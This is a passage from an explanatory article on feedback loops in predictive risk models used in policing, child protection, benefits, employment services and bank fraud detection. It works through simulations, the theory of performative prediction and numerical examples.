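The best-known simulation, in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve* (2016), came before the urn model and supplied its Oakland data. Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, which they made by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated rates of drug use varied little across Oakland, yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

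The disparities in those figures came from the police data the algorithm started with, not from a feedback loop, because extra patrols in that run left the records unchanged. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac reran the year, adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the additions into later predictions. The predicted crime rate in targeted places increasingly exceeded the rate elsewhere. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) instead describes this step as a 20% chance of discovering additional crimes in a targeted place on a given day. Under either description, the researchers chose the 20% figure themselves, so the simulation gives good evidence for the direction of the effect but little for its size.

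Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the researchers reply that their data included reports that led to no arrest. They add that the loop appears whether or not their map of drug use is accurate. They are right about this, because the second run never uses the map. The news outlet The Markup (2021) notes another limit, which is that the study did not examine predictions from PredPol's actual use.

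For *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights generated artificial crime data so that it could compare predictions with the true crime rates. In the first simulation, two districts had the same true crime rate, but one started with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When patrols followed each district's share of recorded crime, the split stayed the same. When a basic machine learning model called naive Bayes made the predictions, one district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

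Naive Bayes produced a runaway feedback loop even when the districts also started with equal patrols. In ten runs, it sent all patrols to the first district five times and to the second five times, taking 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. FRA attributes these loops to the model overreacting to random variation in the data. The simple proportional rule also produced a runaway loop when the true crime rates differed and the public reported about 10% of crimes or fewer.

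FRA also varied how readily people report crimes and how easily police notice them. When one district's reporting rate was more than double the other's and true crime was nearly equal, the district with less crime could end up with most of the patrols. Without any reports, patrols could gather where crime was easiest to see instead of where it was most common.

A second simulation used 25 map cells with equal true crime rates. Five cells started with higher recorded crime (50% higher in the main text, double in the technical annex), and predicted hotspots received five times as many police as other cells. Within a year, predicted crime had risen in those five cells and fallen in the rest. The model also came to overestimate crime in the top cells even when the starting records matched the true rates.

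Real crime moves around, which makes the loop less regular. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing using Baltimore's crime records, under eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any of it. Patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with a simple hotspot map of the past month's crimes, and in three with a map that used a longer history. An agency therefore doesn't need machine learning to create the loop. The slower drift with more history fits the urn model's prediction about forgetting.

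The racial gap in Baltimore widened in some settings and narrowed in others. When the simulation included all crime types, patrols mostly shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what many readers of the Oakland study would expect. But Semsar and colleagues treat recorded crimes as all the crimes that took place, so their simulation can't measure any bias in the records.

### From police districts to families and claims

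Some child protection tools resemble policing software. Technical.ly (2019) reports that the Department of Social Services in Richmond, Virginia, commissioned a tool to predict where child maltreatment will happen. Steif, Harris and Daley explain in *Developing a spatial risk prediction model for child maltreatment* that it makes predictions for small areas, not households. Slides in the National Governors Association's *A Public Health Approach to Preventing and Treating Child Abuse and Neglect* (2019) show a grid of 1,910 cells and a map of "founded" cases, meaning those the agency confirmed. The consultancy Urban Spatial developed the method along the lines of policing programs to predict the number of maltreatment events in each cell.

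The balls in the urn represent the count of confirmed cases in each area. If an agency sent extra investigators to the cells with high predictions and retrained on the cases those investigators confirmed, the urn model would apply with few changes. The Richmond method also uses predictors such as crime and the condition of buildings, which could steady the predictions, though recorded crime also depends on police patrols. *Risk terrain modeling predicts child maltreatment* describes an area model that does not rely on past maltreatment cases, which would remove this particular link between past findings and new predictions.

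Sending help instead of investigators changes the prediction. In *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort*, Green, Glass and colleagues (2025) propose mapping confirmed cases, offering childcare and parenting support in the riskiest areas, and using the results to plan the next round. They were still recruiting a jurisdiction in September 2025. Support could reduce maltreatment in those areas, an effect the urn model doesn't include, or it could bring more professionals into families' homes and so produce more reports.

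Most screening models score individual cases, and they usually estimate rates rather than counts. In the example with 900 checks in A and 100 in B, a model fitted to the checked cases would be trained on 90 problems in A and 10 in B. Both rates are 10%, so the uneven checking does no harm. The feedback loop that eventually sends all checks to one group therefore does not directly apply to a model like the AFST, which its builders trained only on screened-in referrals. Such a model can still go wrong because of hidden information or a strict threshold.

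Small differences between groups also grow when analysts count unchecked people as having no overpayments. Suppose an office makes 600 checks a year across two groups of 1,000 claimants, with true overpayment rates of 10% and 20%. It starts with 300 checks in each group and finds 30 and 60 overpayments. The recorded rates are therefore 3% and 6%, so the office splits the next year's checks one to two. That split matches the ratio of the true rates, but the next retraining doubles the ratio again. The 200 and 400 checks find 20 and 80 overpayments, and the new split is one to four. If each model is trained only on the latest year's results, the first group's share of checks falls from 50% to 33%, 20%, 11% and then 6%. With true rates of 10% and 11%, that share would take about 23 retrainings to fall to 10%.

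Staff who disregard the scores slow this feedback loop and can stop it before it reaches the extreme. If staff in that office divided a quarter of the checks equally between the groups and let the recorded rates decide the rest, the first group's share would settle at about 22%. Staff discretion in Allegheny County likewise kept investigations going at every score level. FRA suggests that its findings have wider implications for uses such as fraud prediction, but stresses that its simulations included no human decision-makers.

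Using many predictors has mixed effects. A model can learn about a rarely checked group from similar people elsewhere, which helps if they really are similar. But a predictor such as postcode can stand in for an area, and a count of earlier investigations can create a loop in which one investigation on a family's file makes another more likely.

The right allocation may also differ from the one in the policing model. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, but a benefit office with few inspectors might reasonably check the 20% group first, since a check there is twice as likely to find an overpayment. Finding all the checks in one group therefore doesn't prove that the loop is faulty. But an urn with rates of 10% and 11% eventually produces the same concentration as one with rates of 10% and 20%, and the office can't tell from its counts which case applies.

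Differences in how easily inspectors can detect a problem still affect a model that scores individuals instead of areas and uses rates instead of counts. Suppose 10% of claimants in each of two groups are overpaid. Wage records expose nearly every case in the first group, but half the cases in the second involve cash income that inspectors miss. Inspectors will then find overpayments in about 10% of checks in the first group and 5% in the second. A model trained on these findings will direct more checks to the first group, and the results of further checks of the same kind will keep matching its estimates.

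## When the agency's own actions change records and outcomes

In the urn model, inspectors can only discover problems. A real investigation also adds an entry to a family's file, may bring in professionals who later report the family, and may prevent the harm the agency was worried about. These changes affect the next model in different ways, so retraining can raise a score, lower it, or make it swing back and forth.

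Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by what the decision changes:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in a social service |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the agency | Claimants tired of repeated checks stop applying for benefits they are entitled to |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | Support helps a parent stop drinking, so the children are safer by the time of the next call |
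| Feature | The predictors on file | An investigation becomes an entry that raises the family's next score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A call that staff close never gets a placement label |
| Outcome | The label, before anyone records it | A training course shortens a job-seeker's spell of unemployment |

Several of these loops can run at once, and they need different fixes. Better sampling can fill in missing people, and better measurement can fix a distorted predictor or label. The individual loop is harder to fix because the data may be accurate. If an office wrongly stops a family's benefits and the family loses its home, the risk to the children really does rise, and correcting the records won't lower it.

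People may also react deliberately, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial feedback loop. In one model they discuss, incidents rise at sites that inspectors ignore and fall at sites they inspect. If benefit claimants behave the same way, checks make the checked group more honest, while the group the model rates as safe gradually becomes less honest.

### Entries in the file

Chouldechova and colleagues warned about the feature loop in their paper on the AFST. Agencies hold more data on poor families, who use more public services, and a model may flag these families partly for that reason. They write that if the model also uses past investigations to produce a high score, it will make the original bias worse.

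Yet the roughly 800 variables available to the team included earlier referrals, services, investigation findings and placements. There was good reason to use them, because reviews of critical incidents in the county had found many families with repeated screened-out calls. Each decision was defensible by itself, but the full history showed that the agency should have intervened.

Suppose a model multiplies a family's odds of placement by 1.3 for every earlier investigation, whatever the investigator found, and staff investigate when the estimate is 12% or more. Two identical families start at 10%. A screener overrides the model and has the first family investigated, and the investigator finds no harm. At the next call about that family, the estimate is 12.6%, so staff investigate again. This investigation and the one after it also find no harm, but they raise the estimate to 15.8% and then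 19.6%, even though the model has not been retrained. The second family's estimate stays at 10%.

A record loop can also correct mistakes. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform that began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation added an accurate observation to the user's history, and the bias eventually disappeared. In child protection, the file would have to record that an investigator found nothing, rather than just count the visit, and the model would have to lower the score accordingly.

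Retraining might also help. Once the model's own scores drive many of the investigations, an entry in the file is weaker evidence that a screener heard something worrying, and a model retrained on new outcomes may give it less weight. But this works only if the entries don't affect the outcome the model predicts. If caseworkers and judges treat a long file as grounds for removal, placements will rise with the number of entries, and retraining will preserve the weight on entries.

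### Does contact with services lead to more reports?

Families who receive services meet more professionals, who may report things that would otherwise go unseen. Researchers call this surveillance bias. *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017) followed children for three years after their first report, using national data on 162,443 children whose families received services and 505,191 whose families did not.

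Within three years, 37.55% of the served children had another report, compared with 29.81% of the unserved children. To see how much of the gap surveillance could explain, Drake and colleagues counted the re-reported children whose new reports all came from mental health or social service workers. These children made up 9.04% of re-reported children in the served group and 7.37% in the unserved group. If services caused that entire difference, they increased the number of re-reported children by 1.84%, or about 0.7 of the 7.7 percentage points between the groups. At three months the increase was 4.54%. Drake and colleagues think the rest of the gap probably exists because agencies gave services to higher-risk families.

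Chaffin and Bard (2006), in *Impact of Intervention Surveillance Bias on Analysis of Child Welfare Report Outcomes*, also found a small effect. As Drake and colleagues summarise it, 27% of 2,618 participants in three family programmes had a new report, and 26% still did after the researchers removed reports made only by programme staff. A second study compared 9,514 families in a nurse home visiting programme with a matched group of similar size. Surveillance accounted for at most 6% of reports on the visited families.

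Holland, Esserman and colleagues reached a much larger figure in *Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement*. They compared 4,015 home-visited families with 15,870 similar ones and measured how investigated reports changed between the last six months of the programme and the six months after it. They attributed 25.6% of the investigated reports on visited families to surveillance. Home visitors made only 10% of the reports in a sample of 194 visited families. The rest of the effect would have to come through other people the programme brought into contact with the family, or from something else that changed when families left.

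The low estimates may leave out some reports that matter to a screening model. Drake and colleagues exclude any child whom a neighbour or another outside source also reported, since someone would have reported that child anyway. That makes sense for measuring whether a child is reported again, but a predictor that counts referrals rises with each extra one. Under a looser definition that includes every re-reported child with at least one report from a service worker, the shares are 22.12% for served families and 18.42% for unserved ones.

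In *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, 94% of re-referred children with documented sources had a later referral from a different kind of source, such as a teacher after a doctor. This suggests that later reports are not simply the same person calling again. Reporters in one system can't see referrals from another, so they are unlikely to be reacting to the family's record. But an investigation can lead a family to new services, and so to new reporters, and the 94% figure doesn't rule that out.

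The effect could carry over to the next generation. Drake and colleagues describe an earlier study in which adults with court-confirmed maltreatment in childhood had 2.53 times the odds of being reported for maltreating their own children, a larger difference than their own accounts of their parenting suggested. The earlier researchers suspected that lasting surveillance explained the gap. Drake and colleagues tested this among 781 young mothers. They found more reports on mothers with a childhood record, but professionals did not make a larger share of those reports, although the sample was small.

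These studies measure the effect of services or past involvement, but none isolates the effect of one additional investigation on later reports. An agency would need that information to estimate the strength of its own record loop. On the available evidence, the extra reporting looks modest for most families already known to child protection and could be substantial in home visiting.

### A label that records the agency's response

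Because caseworkers and judges decide on placements, the label depends on their habits as well as on the harm:

placement rate = harm rate × chance of removal if there is harm + (1 − harm rate) × chance of removal if there is none

Suppose 10% of children in each of two groups are being harmed. The agency removes 60% of the harmed children in the first group and 40% in the second, along with 2% of unharmed children in both, so the placement rates are 7.8% and 5.8%. A model that predicts placement perfectly will rate the first group as riskier, and no test against placement data will reveal a problem.

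This problem arises in Allegheny County's data. Chouldechova and colleagues rebuilt the original AFST and tested it on screened-in referrals. Among children with the top score of 20, about 50% of Black children and 30% of White children entered foster care. They interpreted this to mean that the model overestimated risk for White children relative to Black children. If foster care placement is a sound measure of risk, the remedy is to recalibrate the scores by race. But if the agency removes Black children more readily at the same level of danger, recalibration would build that practice into the model.

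Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that placement may track maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) used the near-random assignment of hotline screeners and investigators to study racial disparities in foster placement. It found that Black children were more likely to enter care than white children with the same potential for later maltreatment. This does not show that the same thing happened in Allegheny County, but it makes placement hard to accept as a neutral measure of harm.

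A constant difference in removal practice can bias a model without creating a feedback loop. A loop forms if scores influence the people whose decisions produce the label. In a hypothetical example, 6% of a certain kind of family would have a child removed if nobody saw a score, and every 10 percentage points of predicted risk add 4 percentage points to the removal rate. The first model predicts 6%, and the rate rises to 8.4%. Repeated retraining raises it to 9.4%, then 9.7%, and eventually 10%. The prediction then matches the outcome exactly, even though four in ten of the removals happen because of the score. Allegheny County withholds the score from investigators to keep this effect small.

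### When help works

Suppose that 20% of cases of a certain kind end in harm if nobody investigates, and 10% if somebody does. Staff investigate any case scored at 15% or more. The first model, fitted to records from before the agency investigated these cases, correctly scores them at 20%. Staff investigate, harm falls to 10%, and the retrained model scores these cases at 10%. Staff then close them without investigating, and harm returns to 20%.

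What happens next depends on whether the agency learns the outcomes of the cases it closed:

| Round | Score, all outcomes recorded | Harms per 1,000 cases | Score, outcomes recorded only after an investigation | Harms per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20%, investigate | 100 | 20%, investigate | 100 |
| 2 | 10%, close | 200 | 10%, close | 200 |
| 3 | 20%, investigate | 100 | 10%, close | 200 |
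| 4 | 10%, close | 200 | 10%, close | 200 |

When the agency sees outcomes for every case, it alternates between good and bad rounds. With selective labels, where it sees outcomes for only some cases, the bad rounds continue because its latest data on these cases come from when its help was working. An agency that never retrained would have 100 harms every round.

Keeping the old records doesn't solve the problem. If the agency starts with 1,000 untreated cases and pools all its data, the score soon moves back and forth between about 14% and 15%. It looks almost constant, but it still crosses the threshold, so staff investigate in one round and close cases in the next.

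A self-weakening loop is not necessarily stable, as Pagan and colleagues caution, and the example shows why. A sharp response can overshoot every time.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues worked out the general theory for medicine in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). In their model, doctors see a risk score, intervene more strongly when it is higher, and then record the outcome. Analysts fit each new score to the latest round only, using patients' characteristics from before the intervention. If z is the current score for one kind of patient, the next score is some function h(z), which slopes downwards because higher scores bring more treatment. Exactly one score, z₀, stays the same after retraining. If h slopes downwards at z₀ with a steepness of 1 or more, the scores end up alternating permanently between two values unless they start at z₀. If the slope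 is gentle enough everywhere, the scores settle at z₀.

For a hotline, suppose families with higher scores receive more support, so that harm equals 20% − c × score, and each retraining sets the score to the last observed rate of harm. When c is 0.5, successive scores are 20%, 10%, 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, and they settle at 13.3%. When c is 1, they alternate between 20% and 0%. The settled score is the risk that remains after the support it triggers, so a manager who mistook 13.3% for the risk without support and cancelled the support would see harm rise to 20%.

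Liley and colleagues give a medical example in which a score correctly identifies a drug as dangerous. Doctors take high-risk patients off it, and emergency admissions fall. A new score that links patients' original prescriptions to these outcomes will underestimate the danger of the drug. They also prove that a better method for fitting a model can perform worse in use, which might lead a hospital to reject an improved model.

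Their results are mathematical. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation that Akhil Vaid and colleagues based on 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted acute kidney injury and death, as ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) explains. The researchers examined three situations:

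- **Retraining a model after use.** An update could make performance worse, because treatment had disrupted the link between a patient's condition and the outcome.
- **Building a second model later.** Preventing one complication can also prevent deaths that would have followed, so a later model of death learns from altered data.
- **Running two models at once.** Acting on one set of predictions makes the other out of date.

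The simulation relied on assumptions about how doctors would respond and how well treatment would work, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular estimate of its size. The second situation matters for counties with linked databases, because a successful hotline tool could distort the training data for an unrelated model, such as one of youth homelessness.

Effective help also makes an accurate model look inaccurate before anyone retrains it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a warning that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, and the model appears to overestimate risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* separates two quantities that determine the size of this apparent error: how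 much an alert raises the chance of an intervention, and how often the intervention prevents the outcome. If both are 50%, a group with a predicted risk of 40% will experience harm in 30% of cases. An auditor can't tell from the 30% alone whether the model was wrong or the help was effective.

How far the self-weakening loop applies to child protection depends on the label, meaning the outcome the model is trained to predict. *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) used the near-random assignment of investigators in Michigan and found that foster care improved children's safety and education, with gains emerging after the children left care. The AFST, however, predicts placement itself, so a placement counts as a "yes" even when it protects the child. Support at home that avoids a removal would lower the recorded placement rate. A model that predicts injuries or repeat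 referrals would be more exposed to the loop, as would one that predicts long-term unemployment.

### When repeated retraining settles down

The theory of performative prediction covers both kinds of loop, those that confirm a score and those that undermine it. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) for the data that arise once the agency uses that model, and ℓ for the prediction loss. Repeated risk minimization means using a model, collecting the data it gives rise to, and choosing the next model to fit those data:

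θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ on data from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that this process converges if εβ/γ is below 1. Valdrighi and colleagues restate the condition, in which the symbols have these meanings:

- **ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model.** If two models differ by a distance of 1, the data they give rise to differ by at most ε. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one data set into the other.
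- **β is the smoothness of the loss.** It limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when a data point moves by a distance of 1.
- **γ is the strong convexity of the loss.** It is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ. When γ is large, the best model is well defined and moves little if the data shift slightly.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so if this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining makes them all converge to the same model.

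In the hotline example, the model is a single number θ, the predicted rate of harm. With the loss ½(y − θ)², both β and γ equal 1. Harm is 20% − cθ, so ε equals c, and the condition requires c to be below 1. A strict threshold violates the condition because moving the score from 14.9% to 15.1% changes harm by 10 percentage points, and so does any smaller step across the threshold, so no finite ε is large enough. This is why the case with a threshold of 15% kept cycling.

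The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that the agency sees every outcome. The example from Valdrighi and colleagues with x = −1 and x = +1 went wrong even though ε was zero.

If retraining converges, it produces a *performatively stable* model, one that is already the best fit to the data its own use generates. People may still fare badly under such a model, because stability concerns only prediction. Suppose a job office offers a course only to people whose predicted chance of finding work is at least 40%. In a certain group, 50% find work with the course and 30% without it. If the office starts with a prediction of 50% for this group, it offers the course and 50% find work. If it starts with 30%, it withholds the course and 30% find work. Both models are stable and perfectly calibrated, so retraining will never move the office from one to the other.

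A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss on the data it gives rise to, out of all possible models. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, write this loss, called the performative risk, as

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Even this can favor the worse outcome. With squared error, the job office's average loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when it offers the course and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 when it does not. Withholding the course makes outcomes easier to predict, so the "optimal" model leaves more people without work. Fybish and Susnjak describe a more serious case in hospitals, where a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

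Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining converges to, including when a model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome for each kind of case has two parts:

average outcome = s + b × current prediction

Here s is the stable signal, the part that does not depend on the model, and b is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes b as β, which is unrelated to the smoothness β above.) With squared error, retraining converges whenever b is between −1 and 1, and the prediction settles at s/(1 − b). In the earlier example where support reduces harm, s is 20% and b is −0.5, which gives 13.3%. In the one where the score encourages removals, s is 6% and b is 0.4, which gives 10%.

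If b is the same for every kind of case, the scores settle at the wrong level but in the right order. Hardt proves that this can still happen when feedback is stronger. Adding a penalty δ on large predictions makes retraining converge as long as b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the prediction then settles at s/(1 + δ − b). With b = 1.5 and δ = 3, a signal of 6% becomes 2.4%. The scores still rank cases correctly, but they can't be read as probabilities.

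The order can change when help works better for some families than for others. Suppose one kind of family has an untreated risk of 20% and responds well to support, with b = −0.8, while another has an untreated risk of 15% and doesn't respond at all. Their scores settle at 11.1% and 15%, so the families who need help more and benefit more from it end up lower on the list. To avoid this, the agency has to estimate counterfactual risk, the chance of harm if it made a particular decision.

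Hardt also shows how to recover s and b from three successive models. In the sequence 20%, 10%, 15%, the score falls by 10 points and then rises by 5, so b is 5/(−10) = −0.5. The stable signal s is 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%, which is the untreated risk. This calculation would be useful to an agency, but its conditions may be hard to meet. Nothing else can change between versions, and Hardt shows that the simple ratio fails if the signal or the feedback drifts. With a label that takes two years to settle, three versions would span at least four years. Every kind of case must also keep appearing in the data, which a strict threshold with selective labels would prevent.

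A stable signal also may not measure harm. In Hardt's example of a video platform, the signal is the quality of a video. In a model of foster placement, it includes the agency's long-standing readiness to remove some children sooner than others. For the two groups with equal harm but placement rates of 7.8% and 5.8%, retraining would converge on predictions that reproduce the difference in placement rates.

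### What an auditor would see

| Mechanism | Direction of the loop | Sign in the agency's data |
|---|---|---|
| Past investigations serve as predictors | Self-reinforcing, unless the model also uses accurate findings | A family's score rises after an investigation that found nothing |
| Services bring families into contact with more reporters | Self-reinforcing, usually weakly | Reports fall when a programme ends, compared with similar families outside it |
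| Scores influence the staff who produce the label | Self-reinforcing | Placements rise with the score, but an outside measure such as hospital-treated injuries does not |
| Low scores lead an office to withhold useful help | Self-reinforcing | Predictions are accurate, but similar people who received help did much better |
| Help prevents the predicted outcome | Self-weakening | Harm falls below the prediction among helped cases, but not among similar cases without help |
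| Retraining withdraws help that was working, with all outcomes recorded | Self-weakening, with repeated swings | The same kind of case moves above and below the threshold from one version to the next |
| Retraining withdraws help that was working, with selective labels | Self-weakening once, then stuck | A kind of case drops out of investigations after an update and gets no new labels |
| Checks deter the people who expect them | Self-weakening | Findings fall in heavily checked groups, while occasional checks elsewhere find more |

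## Simulations of repeated retraining in social services

Most simulations of social service algorithms, including one of New York's foster care system, never retrain the model. They can show how the model's decisions change who gets investigated or helped, but not what a retrained model would learn from the results. A simulation of an employment office and a study of bank fraud both include retraining, with opposite results.

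### A screening algorithm in New York

In *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System*, Du, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) asked what would happen if a simplified version of the AFST took over hotline screening across the state. They trained the algorithm on simulated cases from before November 2017 and ran it for the 2018 fiscal year without retraining it.

The simulation starts from federal records of Black and white children who were in foster care in New York between 2000 and 2017. Their stays fell into two types, short and long. Among children who entered at age ten, the median short stay was 10 days for white children and 9 days for Black children, and the median long stay was 680 days for white children and 804 days for Black children.

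The federal records leave out children who were reported but never placed, so the researchers used assumed rates to account for them. For children who would have a long stay in care, they assumed that screeners accept 70% of reports and investigators confirm 70% of those. For short-stay children, they assumed both rates are 10%. Every 100 long-stay entries into care therefore imply 204 reports, and every 100 short-stay entries imply 10,000.

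Each simulated child had a profile of two random numbers, centred on (0, 0) for short-stay children and on (10, 10), (2, 2) or (1, 1) for long-stay children. The algorithm learned to distinguish children who entered care from reported children who did not. The second group included screened-out children, whom the AFST's builders left out of their training data. The algorithm then made every screening decision, while investigators continued to confirm 70% and 10% of the cases they received.

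The number of children in care rose in all three versions, and it rose most when the two types were easiest to tell apart. The assumptions largely explain this. Du and colleagues trained on equal numbers of children who entered care and children who did not, which puts the cutoff about halfway between the two clusters. That implies roughly these screening rates:

| Who screens | Long-stay children screened in | Short-stay children screened in |
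|---|---|---|
| Human staff (assumed) | 70% | 10% |
| Algorithm, long-stay profiles around (10, 10) | 100% | 0% |
| Algorithm, long-stay profiles around (2, 2) | 92% | 8% |
| Algorithm, long-stay profiles around (1, 1) | 76% | 24% |

In the first version of the algorithm, all 204 long-stay reports go to investigators, who confirm 70% of them, so 143 children enter care instead of 100. The increase depends on investigators confirming 70% of the reports that screeners used to close. If screeners had closed those reports for good reasons, investigators would confirm fewer of them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that sending more cases to investigators might lower the confirmation rate.

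Racial inequality among long-stay children also grew as the types became easier to separate. But in the simulation, Black and white long-stay children have the same screening and confirmation rates and the same profiles, so the algorithm should increase both groups by the same proportion. A difference of 100 children becomes about 143, while the ratio between the groups stays the same.

In some runs with biased reporting, human screeners accepted only 6% of reports about short-stay Black children, compared with 10% for white children. Because entries into care were held fixed, the lower rate means that people were reporting many more Black children who didn't need to enter care, and screeners were filtering out the excess. The profiles given to the algorithm don't differ between the groups, so it accepts the same share of both. If equal numbers had entered care before, about 1.67 times as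 many short-stay Black children as white children would enter under the algorithm. An algorithm can therefore widen a gap even without retraining, because it removes the screeners' correction.

Retraining would change little in the version with well-separated profiles. The second model's data would again show long-stay children entering care and short-stay children staying out, and the model would make the same decisions. It would also have no new short-stay placements to train on.

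### Help for job seekers, with a model refitted at every step

*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022) includes repeated retraining in its simulation. Austria's employment service inspired the model, but all the people in it are artificial.

The population has two groups of equal size. Each person has two skills, one of which is higher on average in the privileged group. Employers respond to both skills, but the employment office sees only the skill that doesn't differ between the groups. One version of the office's model also uses group membership. In half of the experiments, employers favour the privileged group even when skills are equal.

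The office uses logistic regression to predict who will take a long time to find work. At every time step, it adds the people who found jobs to its records and refits the model. People who stay unemployed for too long leave the simulation, so they never enter the records as people who found work.

Help always works, and there is no limit on places. One instalment closes 0.2% of the distance between a person's skills and the maximum. People predicted to have good prospects receive one instalment and return to the job market at the next step. People with poor prospects spend five steps on a longer course and receive six instalments before they try again. The researchers ran 400 steps without help to build up a history, then switched on one of four policies:

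- **Balanced:** both prospect groups receive help.
- **Only low:** only people predicted to have poor prospects receive help.
- **Only high:** only people predicted to have good prospects receive help.
- **Errors penalised:** both receive help, but it is half as effective for people wrongly classed as having poor prospects.

The main measure is the gap in average skill between the two groups of job seekers, averaged over ten runs. The gap did not widen in any of the main experiments. When the model did not use group membership, the gap hardly changed, with one exception described below. When it did, the gap shrank under all four policies, whether or not employers were biased. It shrank least under "only high" and never reached zero.

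Group membership probably helped because it was correlated with the skill the office couldn't observe. The model then sent more disadvantaged people to the longer course, where they gained more skill before their next attempt to find work. But using group membership also led the model to misclassify some people. With unbiased employers, roughly 10–20% of the people classed as having poor prospects had good ones and would have been classed correctly if they had belonged to the other group. With biased employers, the share was about twice as high.

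Helping only people with good prospects reduced the gap between the two groups of job seekers in one case, when employers were biased and the model ignored group membership. Scher and colleagues traced this to privileged people who received help, found jobs quickly and left the pool. The privileged people who remained had lower skills, so the two groups looked more alike. An office that tracks only its current clients could mistake this for progress.

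The main experiments also don't include a model that the office never retrains. They show where the whole system ends up, but not how much of the change comes from retraining and how much from the help.

### Who gets the places when places are limited

*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) presents a toy model of an employment service that has programme places for 40% of job seekers. A place lowers anyone's risk of long-term unemployment by 20 percentage points. High education also lowers the risk by 20 points, while caring duties raise it by 30 points. 60% of women have caring duties, compared with 20% of everyone else. At the start, the service assigns places at random, and 56% of women and 44% of others become long-term unemployed.

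Two policies then use the same risk score. The gap falls from 12 points to 4 if the service helps the people at highest risk, as in Flanders, but rises to 17 if it helps those in the middle of the risk range, as Austria proposed. Under the second policy, a woman with caring duties and low education gets no place, while a man with the same duties and education has a two-thirds chance of one. Total long-term unemployment barely differs, at 50% and 49%.

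Zezulka and Genin stop after one deployment and assume that the policy doesn't change who registers as unemployed. Their numbers can be used to extend the Flemish-style policy to later rounds. Suppose the service retrains only on the latest outcomes, and outcomes don't vary by chance. In the first round, everyone with caring duties gets a place. That lowers the recorded risk of highly educated carers to 40%, below the 50% risk of less educated people without caring duties. The retrained model moves places equal to 8% of all job seekers from the first group to the second, and the gender gap widens to 6.7 points. At the next retraining, the model rates highly educated carers as high-risk again, so they regain their places and the gap returns to 4 points. The gap then alternates between these two values, staying well below 12 points.

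Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, used records of 32,148 Swiss job seekers instead of the toy population, again with one deployment and no retraining. They estimated how well each of six programmes would work for each person. By these estimates, the best programmes lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. The simulation then assigned people to programmes in order of priority, giving each person either the best programme with space left or a random one, to cover the range of choices caseworkers might make.

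Forcing the risk scores to treat men and women alike left a larger gender gap than using the raw scores. The raw scores were higher for women, so women received more places in the effective programmes. Expanding the programmes to two to five times their real size made the difference larger, mostly because the most effective programmes had been the smallest.

### When a flag counts as proof of fraud

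In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied applications to open bank accounts, not claims for benefits. They used more than 500,000 real applications made over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. A bank never learns whether an application it blocked was honest, and Pombal and colleagues report that banks commonly treat blocked applications as confirmed fraud when they train the next model.

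The experiment repeats this practice over four monthly rounds. The first model trains on three months of accurate labels. Each later model also trains on an additional month of data, in which applications are labelled as fraud if an earlier model flagged them, or if that model missed them and the bank later discovered the fraud. In every round, the researchers set the threshold so that the model appears to flag 5% of honest applicants.

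The true share was much higher. Among older applicants, it rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. For younger applicants, the paper describes a threefold increase but prints 15% for both rounds, so at least one of those figures is probably a misprint. The gap between the age groups also widened.

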